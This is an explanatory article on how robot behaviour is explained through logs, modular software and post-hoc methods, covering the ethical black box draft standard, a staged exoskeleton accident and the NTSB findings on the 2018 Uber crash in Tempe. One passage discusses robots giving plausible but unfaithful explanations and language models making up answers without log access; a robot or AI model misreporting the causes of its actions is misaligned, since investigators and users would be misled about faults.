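# Explaining robot behaviour through logs, modular design and post-hoc methods

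## What it means to explain a robot's behaviour

Explaining a robot's behaviour means saying what caused the robot to act as it did. The robot may be a vacuum cleaner, a factory arm, a drone or a self-driving car. An engineer may need the explanation to repair a fault, an owner to decide whether to trust the machine in future, and an investigator to establish why somebody came to harm.

Engineers can get an explanation of a robot's behaviour in three main ways. They can make the robot keep a log, which is a time-stamped record of its sensor readings, internal decisions and actions. They can build its software from separate parts that pass each other messages a person can read. Or they can take a finished robot that was not designed to explain itself and analyse it with methods from explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make AI systems understandable. This last approach gives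 a post-hoc explanation.

### From sensing to action

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's operation as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Cameras, laser scanners and other sensors deliver raw data. Software uses the data to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, chooses what to do, plans a path and sends commands to the motors. The movement changes what the sensors pick up next, and the cycle starts again. The program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into motor commands is called its controller, or policy.

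A modular robot's controller consists of many modules, each of which does one job and runs without waiting for the others. On the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the 3D map updates twice a second, the path planner runs ten times a second and the flight controller runs 200 times a second. Developers usually connect such modules with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free software framework. Each module publishes messages, such as the position of a detected person or a target speed, on named channels that any other module can read. ROS also has tools for recording and replaying data.

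Engineers long built self-driving cars from separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. This design makes debugging simpler and lets engineers replace one part at a time, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) note in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. But it handles rare situations poorly, because nobody can write a rule for every odd thing that happens in a street. Developers have therefore moved towards end-to-end controllers, which are single neural networks that go from sensor data to motor commands with no readable messages in between. In 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code with one such network, in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, extend the approach to other robots.

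*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the loss of interpretability among the serious drawbacks of end-to-end driving, because it makes the system harder to debug and verify, and its safety harder to guarantee. The paper also describes hybrid systems that are trained as a whole but keep some readable intermediate results. Modular systems are not fully interpretable either, because many modules contain neural networks. An engineer can read a person detector's message, for example, without knowing how the detector arrived at it.

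### A robot stops in a doorway

Take an invented case. A delivery robot rolls down an office corridor and stops in an open doorway, with nobody near it.

The log shows that the controller sent the wheels a speed command of zero at 14:03:27 and that the wheels stopped a moment later. From this we know what happened and when, and we can rule out a jammed wheel as the cause because the command came before the wheels stopped.

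If the robot is modular, the engineer can next check the messages between modules. Just before the command, the person detector reported an obstacle 80 centimetres ahead, and the planner responded by setting the speed to zero. So the engineer inspects the detector, and the recorded camera image shows that the obstacle was a long coat hanging on the door.

An end-to-end controller takes in an image and outputs a speed, with no obstacle report in between for the engineer to look up. She can instead cover one part of the image with a grey square, feed the altered image to the network, note the speed, and repeat with the square in a new position. The commanded speed rises from zero to walking pace when the square covers the coat, and stays at zero when it covers any other part. This is a simple form of feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input contributed to an output.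 The test shows that the zero speed depended on the coat, but not whether the network responded to the coat as it would to a person, a closed door, or something that happened to coincide with stopping in its training data.

### Why this and not that

"Why did the robot stop in the doorway?" can be several questions, depending on what the asker thinks the robot might have done instead. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The thing that happened is called the fact, and the alternative, which is often unstated, is called the foil. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if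 the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

The same applies to the robot that stopped in the doorway. If someone asks why it stopped rather than driving through, the answer is that the detector reported a person. That answer doesn't explain why it stopped there rather than a metre earlier, out of everyone's way, because the report would account for a stop in either place. Perhaps the coat came into view late, or perhaps the planner has no rule against blocking doors. A contrastive answer can also be short, because it need only name what made the difference. Some philosophers, however, dispute that every why-question is contrastive. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that a plain why-question may have no hidden foil and may call for the whole unbroken chain of causes. Accident investigators often want the whole chain.

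Foils are alternative outcomes. A counterfactual concerns an alternative cause: had the coat not been there, the robot would have driven on. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, sort questions to robots by the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, which has three rungs:

- Association, written P(y | x), is the probability of a stop given that a coat is in view. A large pile of logs is enough to estimate it.
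- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of a stop if somebody deliberately hangs a coat there, given whatever else the robot observes (z). That takes an experiment, or a causal model good enough to replace one.
- The counterfactual, P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), concerns one past event. Given that the coat was there (x′) and the robot stopped (y′), how likely is it that the robot would have driven on (y) without the coat (x)?

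"Why did you do this instead of that?" belongs on the counterfactual rung, which demands the most knowledge of how the robot works.

Why-questions are only a small part of what people ask. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written scenarios of household robots and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and 28% of those explicitly stated a contrast. Questions about details of what the robot had done made up 21.4%. Participants gave the most importance to questions about how a robot would handle difficulties and make sure it acted correctly. However, the videos were public demonstrations, and companies seldom publish their failures. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports that people who are surprised also tend to want an explanation, so an unexpected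 stop would probably prompt a larger share of why-questions.

The right answer also depends on who is asking. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) presents a draft standard on transparency that distinguishes users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, one level of transparency is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and another is one that answers "what would you do if…?". For investigators, each level builds on the one before. The lowest is a device that records the situation around the robot and can play it back. The next adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Higher levels add the robot's high-level decisions and then its reasons for them.

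An office worker may be content to hear that the robot mistook a coat for a person. The engineer needs the image and the detector's settings to reproduce the mistake. If someone had tripped over the stationary robot, an investigator would want the full timeline and the root cause, meaning the fault or condition without which the robot would not have stopped. The investigator might also distrust a ready-made explanation. The group drafting the standard debated whether systems should interpret their own records at all, because the interpretation could add errors or bias.

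### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which state what actually produced the behaviour. The paper is about language software, but the distinction applies just as well to robots.

Suppose the robot's screen displays "Doorway too narrow". This explanation is plausible, since the robot is wide and the doorway is not, but it is unfaithful. The planner had already found a path with room to spare, so the width played no part in the stop. If the end-to-end version displayed "Stopped because of a coat sleeve", few people would believe it, although it may be exactly right. An explanation can also be faithful when the controller is acting on an error. "The detector reported a person" is a faithful explanation of the modular robot's stop, even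 though no person was there.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, since anyone able to judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the system. They add that explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the program reached its answers.

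A better test is to erase the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the decision changes, then erase the rest and see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg treat interpretability by design as a claim that still needs checking, so modular robots need this test as much as neural networks do. The engineer could delete the detector's report from the recording, replay everything else to the planner and check whether it still orders a stop. If it does, the report was not needed for the stop. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

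Researchers disagree about whether a robot should ever favour a convincing explanation over a true one. Miller allows that it might, where the purpose is to win a person's trust and get them to act well. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For repairs and accident inquiries, their view is clearly safer, since a false cause leads to the wrong repair. The danger is practical now that robots can answer through language models. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that such a model may make up its answers if it has no access to logs. Giving no explanation is also risky, because people then tend to invent one, as Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explainable Agents and Robots*.

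### Why robots are harder to explain than image classifiers

An image classifier's behaviour is a function, y = f(x), that takes a picture and returns a label. To explain a label, one can rerun the same picture a thousand times with small changes. *From Features to Actions* (2026), a paper on AI agents, contrasts this with behaviour that forms a trajectory (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s<sub>T</sub>), where s is the agent's internal state, a is an action and o is an observation. Success or failure then depends on the whole sequence. The same is true of a robot, and the cause of a failure can lie many steps earlier. Suppose a worn wheel had pulled the delivery robot to the left all along the corridor, so that it met the doorway at an angle with the coat filling its view. Covering parts of the final image would show the engineer that the coat mattered, but it would not reveal the worn wheel.

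Each action also changes the next input. Gammelli and colleagues describe how, when a controller learns by imitating an expert, small errors lead the robot into situations missing from the expert's demonstrations, where it makes larger errors. The same feedback makes explanations harder to test. To learn what would have happened if the robot had driven on, the engineer needs camera images from beyond the doorway, which the robot never took. A simulator or a second run can supply substitutes, but neither repeats the original moment exactly. A fault can also come from a late message, even when every module worked correctly. For example, a planner that runs ten times a second may act on information half a second old if its map updates only twice a second.

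A robot's behaviour also depends on its hardware. Lenses get dirty, cables work loose and motors overheat. When a motor fails to carry out a command, even a perfectly faithful account of the controller's output does not explain how the robot moved. A useful log therefore records both the commanded and the measured wheel speed.

### What surveys of the field have found

*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) is a systematic review of methods that let robots explain themselves. Its first search of five databases returned 803 results. Filtering for date, language, relevance and quality left 22 papers, published between 2018 and 2023.

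They concluded that existing systems cannot yet fully cover the complex behaviour of autonomous robots, and their tables support this. Sixteen of the papers dealt with navigation and only three with perception, where the doorway robot went wrong. Eighteen ran their experiments only in simulation. Just one paper, which used a language model to interpret ROS logs, covered all five of the skill groups in the review (perception, navigation, manipulation, decision-making and interaction with people). Sixteen of the 22 systems answered questions, but only four gave contrastive explanations, although Miller and others have written much about them.

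The reviewers found no agreement on what an explanation is. Anjomshoae and colleagues, who reviewed 62 papers, had already complained in 2019 that the field lacked shared definitions. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, define the problem as explaining a robot's actions to the people it works among, which they call goal-driven explainability. The robot must also estimate what its listener is thinking. In their example, someone sends a robot for a cold drink and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Marfil and colleagues still use this definition in 2026. It suits a household robot well but is less suited to engineers and investigators, because Sakai and Nagai regard methods for analysing a trained network as debugging tools and leave them out of their survey.

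There is also no robust way to assess explanations. Only half of the 22 papers proposed any method of evaluation, and that share is probably higher than in the field as a whole, because the checklist the reviewers used to select papers awarded a point for having one. The measures Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues list include credibility, brevity, response time and number of words, none of which measures faithfulness. They also list accuracy, but there is no common procedure for measuring it. Of the four papers that used a physical robot, only one proposed a way to evaluate its explanations.

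## A flight recorder for robots, tried in a staged accident

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that all robots should carry a recorder as standard, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state. Without it, they argued, investigators will struggle to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, or who was responsible, and the public is unlikely to trust robots. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical not to have one.

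Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. A modern one stores more than 1,000 quantities, including the positions of the controls and the autopilot settings. It typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while the equivalent device in a car may keep as little as 30 seconds (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*).

Aviation also has people whose job is to interpret the recordings. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues stress in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that a black box is not a safety mechanism on its own, because investigators have to combine its data with the accounts of witnesses and experts. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues knew of only one agency that had investigated automated-vehicle accidents, the US National Transportation Safety Board. They doubted that the regulators of English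 care homes and workplaces had the expertise to investigate a robot. Air accident investigators work separately from anyone seeking to assign blame, so that witnesses will speak openly. Winfield and Jirotka also want the robot recorder to help establish responsibility, which gives manufacturers a motive to record as little as possible.

The 2020 paper works through an invented inquiry. Rose, an elderly woman with an assistance robot, falls while reaching into a high kitchen cupboard. A neighbour finds her some time later. The robot has raised no alarm and is wandering about the flat. Its recorder holds data from the previous 24 hours, when the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the flat's sensors and its own navigation sensors produced bad data. A cleaner had been wiping the robot down with disinfectant. The investigators draw a why-because graph, a diagram that links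 each event to its causes. They check each link with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the second event would still have happened without the first. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to report it. Working sensors would not have been enough, because the alarm also depended on the connection to the hub. The example explains the method well, but the log was made up to fit the story.

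### The draft standard

Winfield and Jirotka developed the idea in RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project. Its engineers built trial recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, as Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) recounts. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, then published a draft standard, numbered 0.1, for robots that interact with people. It defines three types of record:

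- A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives contact details for a responsible person.
- A single "data data" record describes the contents of the memory, including how many records it holds and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- "Robot data" records, which take up most of the memory, store what the robot sensed, did and decided.

The size of the memory determines the number of robot data records, n. After writing record n, the recorder overwrites record 1, so it always holds the latest n records. The draft sets no minimum for n. With one record every two seconds, 43,200 records would cover a day, and a robot left running for a day after an accident would overwrite its records of the accident.

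Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. When Winfield tested the software on a simulated e-puck, as he describes in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021), the recorder sent the robot a dummy message once a second, and the robot replied with 16 values. The message contained no instruction, but the robot still had to answer it. A recorder inside a robot that runs ROS could avoid this exchange by listening to messages that the modules already publish.

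These are the main fields of a robot data record:

| Field | What it stores | Status |
|---|---|---|
| botT | Time on the robot's own clock | Required |
| actD, actV | Position ordered for a motor, and position it actually had | Optional |
| irSe, tchS, accV | Infrared, touch and accelerometer readings | Optional |
| camF, micI | A camera frame; a sound clip | Optional |
| txtC, txtR | A user's command and the robot's reply, as text | Optional |
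| batL | Battery level | Optional |
| decC | A numeric code for a decision, with a reason in words | Optional |
| chkS | Checksum | Required |

The only compulsory fields in each record are the size and date stamps at the start, the clock time and the checksum. A recorder that stored only times would therefore comply with the draft. This flexibility allows one format to work for both a toy and a care robot, but a manufacturer could also use it to leave out embarrassing data.

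The decision field matters most for explaining behaviour, but even a manufacturer that uses it may leave the reason blank. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and records decision code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". Two of its eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, while the other six read 0.05. An investigator who knows where those two sensors are can check the stated reason against the readings. She would also need a key to the decision codes, since each manufacturer or operator chooses its own.

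The checksum is a short number computed from the rest of the record. If a memory fault alters a character, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic function but does not yet name one. The length is also unsettled, because the notes specify 64 bits, or 16 hexadecimal characters, while the field has room for eight. Either length would reveal accidental corruption, but someone who changed a record on purpose could compute a new checksum to match. A digital signature would be much harder to forge, provided the operator did not control the key.

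*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a paper about software agents, compares two kinds of aircraft record. A flight recorder is trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A logbook the crew write themselves may be honest, but readers have to trust the crew. The draft does not cover hardware, so a recorder that did only what the draft requires would be closer to the logbook.

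### The exoskeleton accident

RoboTIPS planned to test its recorders and investigation method by staging accidents with real robots. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) designed one in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, based on a fall like Rose's and set in a laboratory flat. In February 2024 the project staged an accident with a powered exoskeleton at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

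The exoskeleton, made by Tribonix, attaches to the wearer's arms and powers the elbows so that the wearer can carry up to 6 kilograms. Sensors over the biceps and triceps detect muscle activity, and the controller drives the elbow motors in response. The recorder captured 12 values once per second. Six were muscle-sensor readings and the resulting decision signals, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The exoskeleton sent these values to a laptop by Bluetooth.

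Volunteers acted out a story set in a warehouse. Paul, who wears the exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him with the exoskeleton's extra strength, and Paul denies it. Against his manager's advice, Paul goes back to lifting boxes unsupervised, and a box falls on his face and knocks him out. When the paramedic arrives, he cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff. Only the volunteer who played Paul knew the whole story in advance. The others knew their own roles and improvised their lines. For the second accident, the organisers disconnected the power while Paul was not moving a box.

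Two volunteer investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and then examined the log. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested he had not. But an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so the investigators had low confidence in this conclusion. A recorder that takes one reading per second could also miss a shove, which can take only half a second. And Paul could have pushed with his shoulder without moving his elbows.

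The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power at the moment of the fall, because every value in the log dropped to zero then. This fitted Paul's statement that it had stopped responding to his movements. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but it also reports that someone pointed out in the debriefing that a faulty recorder could produce the same zeros. The team therefore recommended a "heartbeat", a regular log entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. If the heartbeat continued while all the readings were zero, investigators could rule out a power cut. If it stopped too, they might still have to consider a broken Bluetooth link.

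The log could not show why the power had failed. Its 12 values did not include a battery level, although the draft standard has a field for one. Somebody had disconnected the supply, but nothing in the log distinguished this from a flat battery or a loose cable. The investigators still made useful recommendations. They proposed a fail-safe to stop a power failure from locking the exoskeleton under load, and an alarm to warn the wearer if the muscle sensors failed.

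The investigators found the log hard to read and wanted a tool that could plot the values over time or play them back. Robot engineers want similar tools. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for complete logs with time plots, a slider for moving through the recording and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's posture. In hindsight, the investigators would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. They also warned that starting with a log is risky, because it can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

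Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a critical role, but one accident is weak evidence for that. No second team investigated without the log, so it is unclear how much investigators could have learned from the witnesses alone, and Paul had already described the exoskeleton's failure. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, was also not an outsider, since he had co-written the 2020 framework. The plan by Winkle and colleagues, which he also co-wrote, had excluded project researchers from the investigating team. Still, the trial involved a physical robot and a real sensor fault that nobody had planned, and few methods for explaining robots have been tested on either.

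### Choosing what to keep

The exoskeleton produced very little data. If each value takes 8 bytes, a common size for a number with decimals, a day's log comes to:

12 × 8 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 8,294,400 bytes, or about 8.3 MB

Raw colour video needs 3 bytes per pixel. At 640 by 480 pixels, which is a low resolution, and 30 frames per second, it produces:

640 × 480 × 3 bytes × 30 = 27,648,000 bytes per second, or about 27.6 MB per second

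So a full day of exoskeleton readings takes up as much memory as nine frames of video, or 0.3 seconds. A 32 GB memory card could hold more than ten years of the readings but only 19 minutes of the video. Even compressed to 1 megabit per second, the video would fill 10.8 GB a day, about 1,300 times as much as the readings, and many robots have several cameras.

Designers therefore have to choose what to keep. The draft standard suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera frames every ten seconds or less often, and a user's commands whenever they occur. But a delivery robot moving at one metre per second covers ten metres between frames. If it swerved to avoid a child who ran across the corridor, the frames before and after might both show an empty corridor.

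Messages between modules take up far less space than pictures. "Person detected, 80 centimetres ahead" needs a few dozen bytes. In the doorway example, however, the recorded image showed that the "person" was a coat. A log of messages alone would have included the detector's mistake but provided no way to find it.

A robot could also hold detailed data briefly and save it only when something goes wrong. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, recommends black boxes that record sensor input and, if possible, the robot's reasoning in the minutes before an adverse event. This would work well for a collision, which a robot can usually detect. But Rose's robot did not detect her fall, so nothing would have triggered the recorder. Even if something had, the recorder would have saved only the last few minutes, and the connection had been failing on and off for a day.

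### Privacy and robots that read their own logs

A recorder in a home also records the people who live there. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with four microphones and two cameras, Winfield and colleagues wanted to store images, sound and, ideally, both the audio of spoken commands and the robot's transcript of them. In their story, the recorder also stored the locations of Rose and anyone else in the flat. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already identified privacy as an open problem, along with what to record, how often and over what period. The 2022 draft suggests how often to record but has no rules on consent, encryption or access. *Embodied AI* supports black boxes but warns that they would give hackers another place to steal data from.

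Overwriting old records gives some protection against leaks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which concerns software agents, suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation requires it. A household robot could keep different data for different periods, such as images for an hour and motor readings for a month. But an owner who reported a problem the next morning would then have no images to show an engineer.

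Winfield and his co-authors also hope that a robot could use its recorder to answer the question "Why did you just do that?". They concede in a footnote to the draft that this would break the rule of one-way flow, because the robot's control system would have to read from the recorder. Without that rule, a fault in the recorder could change what the robot tells people, and so what they do next. An investigator could then no longer assume that the recorder had played no part in the accident. To avoid this, the robot could write every record twice, once to a sealed store for investigators and once to a separate copy for the program that answers questions, which might be a language model. Whatever the arrangement, Webb and colleagues say that investigators should not treat the robot's own account as neutral.

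### What a neural network could give as its reason

Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) shows that Winfield's early prototype could store entries such as "avoid obstacle right" next to a decision to turn left by 40 degrees. A program with a rule for avoiding obstacles can easily fill in that entry because it has just applied the rule, but an end-to-end controller has no such rule to record.

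Its manufacturer could leave the reason blank, as the draft allows, or run a feature attribution method and store the result, perhaps "left side of image". That result would be a post-hoc explanation, but an investigator might treat it as a recorded fact because it appears in the log. The manufacturer could instead store the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Recording 4,096 of them ten times a second, at 4 bytes each, would take about 14 GB a day, and no investigator could read them without further analysis.

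It would probably be more useful to store what an engineer needs to rerun the decision: the exact input, the version of the network, any memory it carried from earlier inputs and any random numbers it used. She could then cover the coat in the recorded image and see whether the network still ordered a stop. But this requires keeping images that designers have reason to discard because of limited storage and privacy. The images would also have to be exact copies, because compression changes the pixels and could change the decision. One frame every ten seconds is far too few for a controller that issues several commands a second. The draft has an optional field for the robot's version number but none for the controller's, which would have to go into a field that manufacturers can define.

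### Adoption since 2022

The RoboTIPS team presented the draft to a British parliamentary group, according to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, and intended to revise it after feedback. No later version seems to have appeared, and the 2024 exoskeleton paper still cites the 2022 draft. The idea has spread more widely than the draft's format. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends ethical black boxes for AI systems in general. A follow-on project, described in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Ethical Black Box in the Context of Human-Robot Dialogue*, limits the recorder to conversations between people and robots. *AUDITA* (2026) presents its record-keeping system for groups of AI agents as a successor that also works out how much each party contributed to a bad outcome. These are all research or guidance, and none is a commercial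 robot with a recorder built to the draft.

Laws on recording already cover cars, but for other robots the closest to adoption is a proposal from China. On 2 December 2026 the country's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on data recording (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). The public has until 9 December to comment. A data-recording standard need not cover a robot's decisions or reasons, and without a record of these, investigators would still have to infer why the robot acted from what it sensed and did. Another of the nine, on ethics, would require robots to encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set time limits, so manufacturers may have to reconcile the deletion rules with the duty to record.

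## What the logs showed about the Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and controller. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the controller made a mistake.

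Uber's car logged how its software had labelled each object and the path it predicted for the object, sometimes every tenth of a second, whereas the exoskeleton in Bristol had recorded 12 values once a second. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a table of the car's log entries 20 months after the crash, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

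### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just below the speed limit. The woman was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk.

Uber's controller worked in stages. Its radars, cameras and roof-mounted lidar (a laser scanner) detected objects. The perception module tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The controller then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions, and changed the car's plan only if that path crossed the car's.

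| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary, out of the car's way | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the way | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
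| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the way | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
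| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator steers, which switches the controller off |

For about four seconds, the controller tracked an object ahead but predicted that it would stay out of the car's path. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The controller slowed the car by 1.6 mph between 3.9 and 1.2 seconds before impact because its route turned right at the next junction. An investigator with only a record of speed could have wrongly concluded that the car was responding to the woman. A recorder that took a reading every two seconds, as the draft standard for ethical black boxes suggests for motors, would have caught two or three moments out of the 5.6 seconds and missed most of the changes of label.

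### How the predictions went wrong

The controller never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. That mistake might have mattered less without the system's rule for handling label changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same inquiry, explains this rule most clearly.

A program needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving. Uber's controller kept each object's earlier positions as a tracking history, but it stopped using that history when the object's label changed. The woman then became, in effect, a new object with one known position, and the controller usually predicted that she would stay there.

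If a label lasted long enough for another position to come in, the controller combined the new history with a goal, an assumption about what that type of object normally does. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. The controller therefore predicted, at 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, that the pedestrian would continue northwards beside the car, when she was actually walking across the road in front of it.

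Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The controller treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The controller could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

Her movement was fairly easy to extrapolate, since a straight line through two well-spaced earlier positions would have led into the car's lane. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her, and the middle of the car's lane was about 30 feet further on, based on the lane widths in the NTSB report. She covered that distance in 5.6 seconds, which is a brisk walking pace.

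Discarding the history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 seconds the controller had some history and still predicted the wrong path, because an object labelled "vehicle" was assumed to follow its lane. A longer history might have outweighed that assumption, but no label lasted long enough for the table to show whether it would.

### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the controller predicted that the pedestrian, whom it had classified as a bicycle, would be in the car's path. By then the car could no longer steer around her, and two design rules determined how it would brake.

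Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the controller held back from braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The controller did not warn the operator when the pause began.

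After the pause, the controller braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. So in Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the operator had already looked up.

The limits themselves left little room. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Suppose the controller had begun braking immediately, within the same limits, to soften the blow. The car would have lost about

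½ × 5 m/s³ × (1.2 s)² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph

and would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 m/s³. With that change as well, the same method gives an impact at about 27 mph. These sums ignore any delay in the brakes and the extra time that a slowing car would take to reach her, but they suggest that abolishing the one-second pause would have achieved little unless Uber also changed the limit. An earlier correct prediction would have achieved far more.

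The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's controller was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked.

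### What the separate modules revealed

Uber's log recorded labels, predicted paths and plans separately, so investigators could follow the error from one stage to the next. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system labelled her wrongly from the start and derived a wrong path from that label. The planning stage responded correctly to the information it had, because a car need not brake for something that will stay in another lane. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the predicted path was roughly right, but the braking rules prevented a hard stop.

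This explanation is more useful to an engineer than "the car failed to see a pedestrian". A company that believed the sensors were at fault might have bought better lidar and left the prediction rule in place. Uber instead changed the controller to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

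If an end-to-end controller had been driving, the log could still have held the camera images, the lidar and radar data, the car's speed and the brake commands. From these, investigators could have established that the sensors detected the woman and that the car did not brake for her. But the log would have had no label showing that the controller had confused her with a vehicle, and no predicted path. To find out why the car did not brake, investigators would have had to alter the recorded data, perhaps by erasing the bicycle or moving her to a crosswalk, and rerun the network to see when it braked. They might have learned that the bicycle mattered, but they probably would not have found anything as exact as a rule that discards earlier positions, and the network might not have contained such a rule.

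In Uber's design, braking depended on the labels and predicted paths because the planner used the predicted paths to decide whether to change course. If a hybrid controller had produced labels and predicted paths alongside its commands, an investigator would still have had to check that the braking depended on them.

Dividing the software into stages helped to create the fault as well as to expose it. The fault lay in how the prediction stage used another stage's output. Every time the label changed, the prediction stage ignored positions that the car had already measured. An end-to-end controller with a memory of recent images would have had no label change to make it ignore them.

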